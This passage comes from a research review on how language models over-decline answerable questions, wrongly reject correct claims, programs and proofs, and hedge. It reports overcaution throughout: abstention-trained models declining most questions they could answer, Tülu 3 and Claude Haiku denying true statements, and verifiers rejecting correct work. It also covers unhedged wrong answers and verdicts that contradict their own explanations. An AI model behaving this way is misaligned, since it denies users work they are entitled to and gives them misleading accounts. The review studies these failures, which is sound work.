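Trust-Align 3B's poor choice of which questions to decline is harder to justify. The original 3B model scored 43% on the questions that Trust-Align 3B declined and, by subtraction, about 57% on those it attempted. The gap would have been much wider if Trust-Align 3B were good at identifying questions it would get wrong. The other models in the study scored nearly as well on the declined questions as they did overall, averaging 65.7% and 68.5% respectively.

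Abstain-R1's result was much milder. It attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions and scored 44.9%, about four points below its original model. Much of its caution came from the prompt it was trained with. Giving the original model the same prompt raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7% and lowered attempts to 75.9%. Training then raised correct abstention by another 12 points and lowered attempts by fewer than three, so it lost far fewer attempts per point of correct abstention gained than the prompt alone did.

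Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention training moves models along the existing tradeoff rather than beyond it. This conclusion is fair for all three models when they are compared with the 27 others tested. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's rate of correct abstention and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. However, the comparison under a single prompt suggests that training improved Abstain-R1's ability to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

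### Whether the method, the data or the test makes the difference

Part of the difference between confidence training and abstention training comes from how researchers score answers. A model trained to state its confidence gets full credit for a correct answer given with 25% confidence, while a model trained to abstain gets none if it withholds the same answer. A confidence-trained model can therefore become less decisive without losing accuracy. An application that showed users only answers with at least 90% confidence would hide many of the HotpotQA-trained model's correct answers about everyday knowledge.

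Abstention training also doesn't have to erase what a model knows. Damani and colleagues trained one model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the same 50% threshold as λ = 1. When they then told it never to abstain, it got 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions right, the same as the calibration-trained model. Nobody seems to have tried this test with the Trust-Align models.

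Training a model to decline questions may work better than withholding its low-confidence answers. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics under different penalties for wrong answers, using a confidence threshold suited to each penalty. The models trained to decline scored higher whenever there was a penalty, and about the same when there was none.

Training data and rewards explain much of the variation among models trained to abstain. Liang and colleagues changed only the penalty for needless abstention, and Mohamadi and colleagues changed only λ, but each change had a large effect on abstention rates. A developer who includes answerable questions in training and penalizes the model for declining them can avoid most of the damage, though probably not all.

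DeclineCraft may also be an unfair test of the Trust-Align models. They had learned to decline whenever the documents lacked the answer, but DeclineCraft also lets a model answer from memory. In a separate experiment, Thakur and colleagues told models with no abstention training to answer only from the supplied text, and these models declined 33% to 78% of the answerable questions. However, they saw only one passage per question, and in less than half the cases it was the passage the question was based on.

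In the main test, the search tool found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions. A model that followed the documents-only rule perfectly would have declined at most 9% of them, but the Trust-Align models declined more than 56%, so the difference in rules explains only a small part of the loss. An unfamiliar prompt may explain more, since Trust-Align had to use the benchmark's prompt while Abstain-R1 kept its own. The rest is probably over-caution from training, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training.

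The prompts also make it harder to apply these results to conversation. The calibration tests asked for a confidence score and the abstention tests invited the model to say "I don't know", but an ordinary user does neither. One prompt more than doubled an untrained model's rate of correct abstention, so a model that declines half the questions on a benchmark might decline far fewer in a chat, or might express the same doubt through caveats, which none of these abstention tests counted.

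## Traced side effects outside the trained task

A model can express doubt in situations where it wasn't trained to, for at least three reasons. It may learn to associate doubt with the wrong cue, training may change how it represents itself, or a correction may go too far. Researchers have traced an example of each, though the overcorrection involved counting rather than doubt. None of the experiments trained a verifier, so they show how such a side effect could arise but not how likely it is.

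### Doubt attached to the wrong cue

Tülu 3 is a family of chat models that the research institute Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 published the training data, so other researchers can look for the examples that caused a particular behavior. The data contains roughly 940,000 examples, including a set called coconot with about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users and reject false assumptions. About 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented something they didn't invent. One is "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the example response is that he didn't invent it.

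In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that Tülu 3 had learned to give this kind of response even when the user was right. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had. This is a clear case of false rejection at the second distance, since nobody had asked the model to check anything. The "chunks" are the separate datasets that developers combine, each made for one purpose, and models can learn unintended patterns from them. All 250 of the invention questions Tülu 3 was trained on had a false premise, so this was one-sided training on a very small scale.

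Murray and colleagues tested whether the invention examples were responsible by training models with different numbers of them and different numbers of examples that correctly answer questions about true inventions. Removing denials or adding correct answers made the models less likely to reject true inventions. Every model still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The developers could therefore have reduced false rejection while keeping a high error detection rate.

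Another test compared models trained with and without the rest of coconot. Models trained without it had a lower background rate of denying true claims about inventions, so its examples of other kinds of pushback had apparently made the model readier to deny these claims too. This is some of the most direct evidence that learning to object in one setting can cause wrong objections in another, although the two settings are similar because both involve a user's false assumption.

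The 250 examples make up less than 0.03% of the training data, and other habits came from similarly few examples. Training on 220 examples about its own identity led Tülu 3 to claim sometimes that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Several examples of refusing to give technical details of the iPhone 13 led it to refuse ordinary questions about that phone. Balancing a verifier's training data overall may therefore not be enough to prevent such habits. If half of all the proofs are correct but nearly every proof by induction is flawed, the verifier could learn to reject proofs by induction.

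Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 has a stranger habit. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it replied: "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Murray and colleagues tried 60 versions of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku answered "No" every time to 33 of them and never to 16. Small differences in wording could decide the result:

| Question | Share of "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
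| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7, correct? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |
| Is 2+5≠7? | 100% |

The right answer to the last question is "No". A model that had judged the sum wrong would have answered "Yes", so at least part of the habit seems to be a tendency to begin with "No" after certain wordings. A single measured criterion would hide this by averaging over wordings that always trigger the habit and wordings that never do.

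Nobody has traced the Haiku habit to its source, since Anthropic's training data isn't public. The study's scoring instructions include a suspicion that developers had overdone training against hallucinations and conspiracy theories. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so the suspicion deserves some weight, but it isn't a finding.

Murray and colleagues also report that 52% of the outputs they collected from Haiku 4.5, and 85% of those from Tülu 3, wrongly contradicted the user. The outputs came from an automated search that wrote hundreds of prompts per round, kept those with the worst responses, and used their features to write more, so these figures are not everyday rates. But the failures recurred when the researchers reworded prompts from the search in 20 ways and sampled each version 100 times, with failure rates generally still in the tens of percent.

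These habits probably appear less often in ordinary use. Placing earlier exchanges before the question made Tülu 3 less likely to deny true inventions, even when those exchanges were denials. Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions its apps give Claude, also greatly reduced the failures. Further training was less reliable. The researchers followed three other accidental habits through Tülu 3's preference training and reinforcement learning. These stages sometimes strengthened the habits and sometimes weakened them, but generally didn't remove them.

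### A changed self-image

Cognitive behavioral therapy rests on Aaron Beck's theory that core beliefs, such as "I am incapable", shape how people react to events, how they explain them and whether they try. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, asked whether training could produce the same pattern in a language model. They had GPT-4o write brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone with one of six beliefs would. Three of the beliefs were negative (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and three were their opposites. For each belief, they then trained a separate version of each model on about 343 reactions.

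A questionnaire about everyday situations checked whether the trained beliefs had spread to matters the training had not covered, such as coping, memory and explaining events. Training made all ten tested models choose responses that fitted the trained belief more often, by 14 to 24 percentage points.

The researchers also tested a smaller group of models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, with "I don't know" added as an option. The table shows the average probability each version gave that option, counting only questions that both versions answered correctly when it wasn't available.

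| Model | "I don't know", trained as incapable | "I don't know", trained as capable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

Training on remarks about things like late buses changed whether models gave factual answers that they could get right. This is the best evidence so far for the character hypothesis as it applies to doubt. Wu and colleagues predicted before running the test that the incapable and capable pair would differ most. However, they decided only after the test to restrict the comparison to questions that both versions got right.

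They checked several simpler explanations:

- **Lost knowledge.** Without the extra option, the two versions' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.
- **Copied wording.** The phrase "I don't know" occurred in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions. It occurred in 5 of the "worthless" ones, which had a smaller effect.
- **General negativity.** Across all the questions, the incapable version gave "I don't know" 6.8 to 15.8 points more probability than the capable version did. The other two pairs of beliefs always produced a smaller gap. In Gemma, however, the gap for worthlessness was 7.4 points against 11.9 for incapability, so a good part of the effect there could be negativity.
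- **Fine-tuning itself.** Training on emotionally neutral reactions did not reproduce the spread of beliefs on the questionnaire.

The ratios compare two trained versions with each other, so some of the difference may come from the capable version choosing "I don't know" less often than the original model would. The test measured the probability of an option without having the models write anything, so it doesn't show how they would phrase an answer. The beliefs also weakened outside the training setup, in which the model played an ordinary person talking to a counselor. With an assistant prompt or no system prompt, the shift on the questionnaire was 44% to 88% of its original size.

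Self-doubt of this kind may also make a model less argumentative. In the three Llama runs, the incapable version was 11 to 47 points more likely than the capable one to change its answer after pushback, though Qwen and Gemma showed no such difference. A suspicious verifier would make the opposite error and reject what users tell it.

Verifier training need not teach a model to believe that it is incompetent. A verdict that step 4 of a proof divides by zero is about the proof, and consistently getting such verdicts right gives the model no reason to doubt its own ability.

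### A correction that goes too far

Training can also replace one mistake with its opposite. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) taught Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to misread "at most n" as "less than n", and then tried to remove the misreading. It made the model leave out any price of exactly 16 when counting prices that were at most 16.

To correct this, the researchers used *self-play*, in which a model writes its own practice problems. The model attempted each problem eight times. For each problem, a copy of the model without the misreading wrote a program whose output was the answer key. The researchers then trained the model on attempts that matched the key, using only problems it had solved one to seven times.

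The planted examples always included the limit in the list, and the model followed this pattern when writing problems. Only 4 of its 10,924 problems about "at most" left the limit out. In nearly all the others, the misreading gave too low a count, so the corrections raised it.

The researchers tested the result on lists that contained the limit, where the old reading was wrong, and on control lists that didn't, where it was right. These are the shares of sampled answers before training and after three rounds:

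| Run | Correct when the list contains the limit | Too high on control lists |
|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 3% → 58% | 7% → 38% |
| Strong planting, second run | 3% → 28% | 6% → 24% |
| Weak planting, first run | 5% → 23% | 1% → 24% |
| Weak planting, second run | 5% → 29% | 1% → 18% |

In the first run, the number of control answers that were exactly one too high rose from 24 to 95 out of 400. After six rounds, 88% of answers were correct on lists containing the limit, but 46% of answers on the control lists were too high. The model's most likely answer was right on 23 of the 50 control lists, down from 37. If the test had used only lists containing the limit, the problem would have looked almost completely fixed. In comparison runs without the corrected answer key, at most 7% of control answers were too high.

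When a list had values above the limit, the model tended to include the nearest one in its count. One of its solutions listed 17 among the prices that were "at most 16". The model hadn't simply learned to add one, because it never counted too high on the 12 control lists where no value exceeded the limit. Its new rule is wrong, but it gives the correct answer on almost every problem the model had trained on.

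Chauhan and colleagues offer three explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them. The first is that the corrections were one-sided. The second is that selecting solutions by their final answer let in bad reasoning, since 95 of the 840 training solutions listed a value above the limit and still reached the right total. The third is that the planted examples may have taught the model to expect the limit to be in every list.

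An obvious remedy is to add lists without the limit. The researchers asked the model to write such problems, but all 2,061 results they could check included the limit, so the remedy remains untested. Developers who plan to have a biased verifier write its own balancing examples may have the same problem.

All of this concerns counting in one small model, and nobody has shown that training for doubt overshoots in the same way. The nearest equivalent would be a lenient verifier trained only on the flawed proofs it used to accept. It might learn a rule that rejects those proofs but also rejects correct ones with similar features.

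### Withholding in small talk

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, show how far withholding can spread when researchers push a model toward it directly. They compared three models' internal activity on answerable questions and on unanswerable ones, which lacked evidence, posed insoluble mathematics problems or rested on false premises. They then extracted the main direction of difference and steered each model along it while it responded to 50 conversational openers.

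Steering raised the models' abstention rate on the openers from 8–14% to 64–90%. Steering in a random direction of the same strength gave a rate of 4–10%. When the opener was "Hey man, what's up?", Llama 3.1 normally answered that it was just there to help, but under steering it replied that there was no prior conversation or context.

Here the model abstains even at the fourth distance, where there is no claim to judge. But the researchers did no training, and they chose a steering strength that reliably produced abstention. The result means that a strong enough change along this direction would affect small talk, but it gives no reason to think that verifier training would produce a change that strong.

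### Which mechanisms could verifier training set off?

The most plausible side effect seems to be that the model learns to attach doubt to the wrong cue. This could happen easily, because verifier training typically repeats similar prompts many times and flawed work can cluster in one part of the data. The same repetition could also keep the doubt from spreading to other tasks. The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* points out that consistent patterns in training data, such as a fixed system prompt, can make a model learn a behavior only for cases where the pattern is present. A verifier might then be harsh under its grading prompt and behave normally elsewhere. The risk of misplaced doubt would be greatest for everyday messages that resemble the training material, such as a pasted calculation followed by "Is this right?"

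Developers who try to make a verifier less lenient risk overcorrecting if they measure progress only on flawed work. The verifier would probably then reject correct proofs that closely resemble flawed ones, so the problem would stay within the checking task. Repaired proofs like those in *AdvancedMathBench* should help, because they provide such correct proofs, which the self-play experiment lacked.

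A change in the model's self-image would affect the widest range of behavior, but it seems the least likely side effect. Verifiers judge work rather than express feelings about themselves, and they are usually trained on both approvals and rejections. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the reactions with neutral ones, the trained belief became weaker.

The most likely exception is a model that checks its own answers to hard problems and finds most of them wrong. When Wu and colleagues presented the same reactions as the thoughts of a character named Sam, the model's choices about itself still shifted by at least about three quarters of the original amount, so beliefs did pass from the character to the model. But a verdict is much less personal than those reactions, and the self-verification and VeriThinker experiments described earlier point toward less self-doubt. Neither set of experiments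 measured how often the models chose "I don't know" on questions they could answer, which is where a changed self-image had its effect.

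## How existing models treat correct work when asked to check it

Researchers have also tested released models without training them further. These tests show how often a model rejects correct work when checking it, but they don't show which part of its training is responsible, because released models go through many kinds of training and developers rarely publish the details. Nearly all the results concern the first distance, within the checking task itself, and most of the models tested are older than the best ones now available.

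### Valid causal claims

Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5k*, built a benchmark of 5,147 short scenarios, most of which come with a claim that one thing caused another. Sometimes the evidence supports the claim, for example because a lottery decided who received a treatment. Sometimes there is a trap, such as a hidden common cause. On a set of the simplest questions, the researchers scored acceptance of valid claims and rejection of invalid ones separately:

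| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% |

Geng and colleagues call Haiku's pattern the "skepticism trap". Haiku would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of invalid claims. Its sensitivity is about 1.5 and its criterion about −1.0, by the formulas given earlier. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, its accuracy would have been about 77% instead of 68%. Its bias toward rejecting claims therefore explains part of the poor score, and its weak ability to tell valid claims from invalid ones explains the rest.

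The number of claims behind these percentages is uncertain. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, reports the same results and says that each model judged 50 valid claims, which gives Haiku's 40% a confidence interval of 26% to 55%. But the paper's breakdown lists only 50 questions of this type, including both valid and invalid claims. The percentages fit 50 valid claims better than 25, since 90% of 25 is not a whole number. The two papers also give different versions for the Sonnet model, 3.5 and 4.5.

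One of Haiku's mistakes suggests that it was using an unusually strict definition of a cause. It rejected the claim that striking a match caused it to light, because oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary. Almost nothing would count as a cause under that definition. A model could make this mistake without being suspicious of the evidence, and a clearer definition in the prompt might fix it.

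Chang suggests that safety training may teach models to refuse as a shortcut, but acknowledges that nobody can establish this without the models' weights and training records. The comparison between models gives this idea little support, because OpenAI also trains its models for safety and GPT-5.2 accepted 90% of the valid claims. Haiku's skepticism also didn't make it hard to persuade. On a separate set of 304 causal questions, it abandoned 76% of its correct answers when told in a follow-up message that its answer might be inaccurate.

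The same research includes a possible case of excessive hedging. On questions about what would have happened in different circumstances, models could answer "valid", "invalid" or "conditional", and GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. In an example from Geng and colleagues, a machine beeped after Bob pressed a button. They label the claim that it wouldn't have beeped if he hadn't pressed the button "valid", so they treat "conditional" as over-hedging. But Chang marks "conditional" as the right answer to an almost identical question about Alice, a button and a light. If the people writing the questions can't settle whether a hedge is appropriate, the 92% figure is weak evidence that the model hedged too much.

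### Correct programs

Code is easier to label because researchers can run it. For *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. They asked five models to judge whether each program met its written requirement without running it. With one prompt, the models had to give only a verdict, and with another, a verdict and then an explanation. With the fullest prompt, they had to give a verdict and, if it was "no", an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs on HumanEval, one of the three task collections.

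| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. The fullest prompt raised that rate for all five. Adding only a request for an explanation raised it sharply for GPT-4o and Llama, left it roughly unchanged for Gemini, and lowered it for Mistral on all three collections.

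The models that became harsher didn't become much better at finding bugs. On HumanEval, the sensitivity of four of the models changed by less than 0.3 between the plainest and fullest prompts. It fell slightly in two, rose slightly in one and barely changed in the other. Their criterion fell by 0.2 to 0.7. GPT-4o's criterion fell by about 1, though its sensitivity is hard to estimate because it caught every bug under the fullest prompt. On the larger MBPP collection, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones when it gave only a verdict. Under the fullest prompt, it accepted almost none of those 19 but rejected 451 correct programs.

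All the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the request for an explanation must have affected the verdict, rather than the explanation itself. One possible reason is that the fullest prompt describes at length what to do after a "no" but gives no further instructions for a "yes", which could suggest to the model that the program is probably faulty.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the explanations models gave for rejecting correct programs. In almost half, the model claimed in general terms that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement; in 13%, it claimed there was an error at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "at most"); and in 12%, it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. When GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, the model had nearly always answered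 "no" and then described the code as correct, much as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with 5 + 8 = 13.

Some rejections may be defensible, because a short written requirement can have more than one reasonable reading and the benchmark accepts only one. This ambiguity seems unlikely to explain most of them, given how much the rejection rate changed with the prompt while the programs and requirements stayed the same.

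Running the code corrects many of these mistakes. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions through tests. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or broke something, they overturned the rejection. On HumanEval, this filter cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% and only slightly increased the number of buggy programs accepted. But it used the benchmark's own tests, which largely determine whether a program counts as correct, so it would help less on a project with poor tests.

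### Context can move the criterion without training

Two experiments that used signal detection theory changed only what a model read before giving its verdict. The added text made models harsher in one experiment and more lenient in the other.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five models to approve or reject restaurant recommendations on the basis of customer reviews. A recommendation had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion, and a review that revealed the problem was always on display. The researchers then added an account of how the recommending model had supposedly checked its choice. The most elaborate version went through every criterion and said that the model had re-examined the evidence for one of them. These are the averages across the five models:

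| Account of the checking | Errors caught | Correct choices rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a re-examination | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

A confident account of thorough checking made these reviewers reject more correct work, though one might expect it to make them careless. Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and Chen and colleagues found no clear trend in either.

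Sensitivity changed little, but this test couldn't measure it well. The models caught almost every error from the start, and when a model catches all of them, the value of d' depends on a statistical correction for perfect scores. With harder errors, the accounts might have helped or hurt detection. The test also had only 19 tasks, though leaving out any one made little difference.

Some of the harshness was reasonable, because the reviews in the results above didn't name the restaurants. A model often couldn't tell whether a complaint about prices concerned the recommended restaurant, and about 60% of the explanations for rejecting correct choices mentioned this problem. Adding the names eliminated this objection and reduced qwen3-next-80b's false rejections under the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. That was still well above its 25% rate with the names but no account. About half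 of the remaining explanations, across all the models, treated a criterion as failed when no review had confirmed it.

In the worst case, the model's stated confidence did not help identify its wrong rejections. Qwen3-next-80b reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Google's gemma-3-27b was almost 16 points less confident when it was wrong, so a developer could at least send its low-confidence rejections to a person for review.

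In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) gave three open models step-by-step mathematics solutions that human experts had marked as correct. Before some solutions, the model saw a finished exchange in which it had checked a different solution and then been through a repair step. Before others, it saw an exchange of similar length about something else. The models rejected fewer of the correct solutions after seeing the check and repair, with rejection rates 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower. The reduction appeared in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings of the instructions.

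The criterion moved toward acceptance in all 15 combinations, and the shift was statistically significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. The change in sensitivity was never significant, but a small improvement is possible because most estimates were slightly positive and the design measured sensitivity only half as precisely as the criterion.

Leniency helped here because the models had been too harsh. Without the earlier exchange, Ministral-3-14B rejected 69% of the correct solutions. One of the researchers examined 50 of those rejections and judged 41 to be wrong and 8 to be defensible under a stricter standard. With the main set of instructions, the earlier exchange lowered the three models' error detection by 0.3 to 1.6 points, which was less than they gained on correct solutions. The result may not apply to every model. The researchers had excluded two Gemma models because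 they hardly responded to changes in framing, and one of them became slightly harsher after the earlier exchange.

An earlier exchange that found and corrected a real error made Ministral more lenient than the ordinary exchanges did. This is hard to explain if models copy the tone of the conversation, so that a favorable verdict on the previous solution leads to another. The researchers don't identify a single mechanism, and different parts of the exchange mattered for different models.

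Letting the models reason before answering cut false rejections from 18.5% to 6.3% in one Qwen model and from 23.2% to 5.9% in another, a larger effect than that of the earlier exchange. The earlier exchange still reduced the rate by a similar proportion.

If a few paragraphs of context can move the criterion this much, researchers comparing a model before and after verifier training need to use identical prompts and conversation histories. Otherwise they could mistake an effect of the context for an effect of the training. The results also suggest that developers may be able to correct a harsh verifier by changing its instructions instead of retraining it.

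### When every check must pass

A checking system can also be strict because of how it combines verdicts. In the earlier example, a proof had to pass eight independent checks that each wrongly rejected 5% of correct proofs, so 34% of correct proofs failed. The benefit is that even if each check misses half of the flawed proofs, only about 0.4% of them pass all eight.

Repeated checks by the same model are far from independent. The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* accepted 81.4% of correct proofs when it checked each one once. When a proof had to pass all eight checks, it still accepted 79.4%, while eight independent checks would have accepted only about 19%. Requiring eight passes raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, but independent checks would have rejected practically all of them. The verifier evidently tends to give the same verdict on a proof each time, so repeating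 the check rejects few additional correct proofs but also catches fewer flawed ones than independent checks would.

The researchers ran the same test during the verifier's training, adding one component at a time and measuring the result on 94 proofs held out of training. This test can therefore identify a cause, unlike tests of finished models. The last two columns are calculated from the rates.

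| Version | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before verifier training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.75 | +0.33 |
| Trained with rewards for sound explanations | 66.1% | 72.1% | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| With difficult proofs added, many of them flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| With repaired, correct proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 1.63 | +0.08 |
| With all eight checks required | 79.4% | 85.0% | 1.86 | −0.11 |

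Adding the difficult proofs left sensitivity almost unchanged and made the verifier more likely to reject proofs, as expected from the argument about one-sided rewards, although the data wasn't entirely one-sided. Adding about 1,200 correct proofs more than reversed this shift toward rejection and gave the largest gain in sensitivity. Differences of a few points mean little on such a small test set, but acceptance of correct proofs rose by almost 25 points at that stage. This is some of the best evidence that the balance of a verifier's training data affects false rejection, though only on the task it was trained for.

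A strict rule can also reject everything because of a software fault. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes and required approval from three different models. In 10 of the 12 cases that reached this stage, the Claude verifier returned an error or a response that the program couldn't read. The system recorded each of these as a refusal to approve, so no proof could have passed, and the result looked the same as a careful rejection by all three models.

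Requiring both verifiers to agree was still useful. In three cases the Gemini verifier approved a supposed solution that the GPT verifier rejected, so a system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution each time. Xu and colleagues had no proofs known to be correct, so their experiment can't show how often requiring agreement would reject correct proofs. It does show that anyone measuring false rejection should count failed checks separately from negative verdicts.

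### Models that accept too much

Many models instead accept too much flawed work. On the 888 expert-labeled proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the correct proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% and rejected 73.3%. These rates imply that the two models distinguish correct from flawed proofs nearly equally well (sensitivity of about 1.5 for Opus and 1.4 for GPT-5.5), but that Opus leans much more toward accepting (criterion of about +1.05, compared with +0.09).

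GPT-5.5 accepted fewer flawed proofs than Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much smaller model (112 versus 251), but its stricter standard also led it to reject more correct ones (95 versus 17). In a breakdown of its mistakes, 94 of those 95 rejections came from treating something harmless as a serious fault, such as the absence of a routine step that mathematicians normally leave out.

Models are especially lenient toward their own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions. The models checked their own answers and those of other models, both from the same family and from different families. Stronger problem solvers were more likely than weaker ones to approve wrong answers from themselves or their family. This tendency disappeared or slightly reversed when the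 answers came from other families.

A likely reason is that a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when checking, such as misunderstanding the question in the same way. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking, whether or not the two models came from the same family.

They also compared two generations of Qwen models before and after the training that teaches them to reason. When the trained models checked their own answers, they rejected fewer right ones and accepted more wrong ones. The training also made them more useful for checking answers from other model families. It mainly rewarded solving problems, so these results don't show what verifier training would do. But they are a reason to doubt that training on hard reasoning generally makes a model suspicious of its own work. They also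 mean a verifier could look lenient on its own answers and harsh on a user's, so researchers need to test both.

False rejection can also be very rare. RPCBench, a test of premise checking, included 4,400 sound requests as a control, and models wrongly criticized only 24, or about 0.5%. That is far below the rates for causal claims, programs and proofs, so a model that rejects a quarter of correct programs won't necessarily dispute a quarter of the sensible things its users say.

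## How much deployed assistants hedge

Most people ask an assistant questions rather than asking it to check something, so before blaming verifier training for excessive hedging, it helps to know whether released models hedge too much in ordinary answers. On factual questions, the available counts suggest that they more often hedge too little.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question once in full and once with its subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They didn't ask the models for a confidence level, so any hedging was spontaneous. Two raters checked the answers for phrases such as "I think" and "might".

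Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge. Of the right ones, 11.1% did carry one. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 72 | 128 | 36% |
| Unhedged answers | 579 | 390 | 60% |

Only 36% of the hedged answers were right, so as a group they warranted doubt, and a model can't determine in advance which of its uncertain answers will be right. The hedges on right answers are therefore not evidence of excessive hedging. The larger fault is the 390 wrong answers in the second row, which the models didn't hedge. If we treat a hedge as a flag for error, the models had a sensitivity of about 0.5, meaning their hedges separated wrong answers from right ones poorly, and a criterion of about +0.95, meaning they tended not to hedge.

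Removing the subject of a question made little difference to how the models worded their answers. They asked for clarification or declined in about a third of these cases and guessed in the rest. Of the 471 guesses, 52% were wrong, but only 27 included the model's assumption or a note that something was missing.

The study probably undercounts hedges. Its raters put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category together with plain statements, so "probably 1648" might not have counted as a hedge. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged caveats. The raters initially agreed only moderately about what was a hedge, and had to reread the definitions and score the hedging again. Many of the questions were harder than everyday ones, and some came from a test built around common misconceptions, so the averages could conceal needless hedging on easy questions.

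### Doubt in reasoning traces

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, and expressions of doubt have clearly become more common in these reasoning traces. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur et al., 2026) compared eight small open models trained to think at length with seven that had no such training. GPT-4o labeled 15,282 responses to six benchmarks of text and image problems. Depending on the benchmark, it found doubt, ambiguity or confusion in 25% to 85% of the thinking models' responses, compared with 4% to 28% of the others'. Part of the gap probably comes from length, since a longer response is more likely to express doubt somewhere.

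Responses that expressed doubt were right 14 percentage points less often on text problems and 16 points less often on image problems. This gap isn't bad in itself, because useful doubt should be more common when a model is wrong, and doubt unrelated to correctness would be worse. Nyandwi and colleagues, however, present the gap as a sign that training has encouraged the wrong behavior.

In their most careful test, the researchers had two versions of Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. They compared attempts at the same problem because hard problems could cause both doubt and errors. In the ordinary version, attempts with doubt were right 9 percentage points less often, so doubt gave some indication that an answer was wrong. In the thinking version, the difference was less than one point, so at least in this small model, doubt in the longer traces did not indicate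 whether an attempt had succeeded.

GPT-4o also rated whether each response's certainty matched the strength of its reasoning, and the thinking models did no better than the others overall. This rating is less trustworthy than the first because GPT-4o was given the correct answer, which makes it easier to call a confident argument overconfident when its conclusion is wrong.

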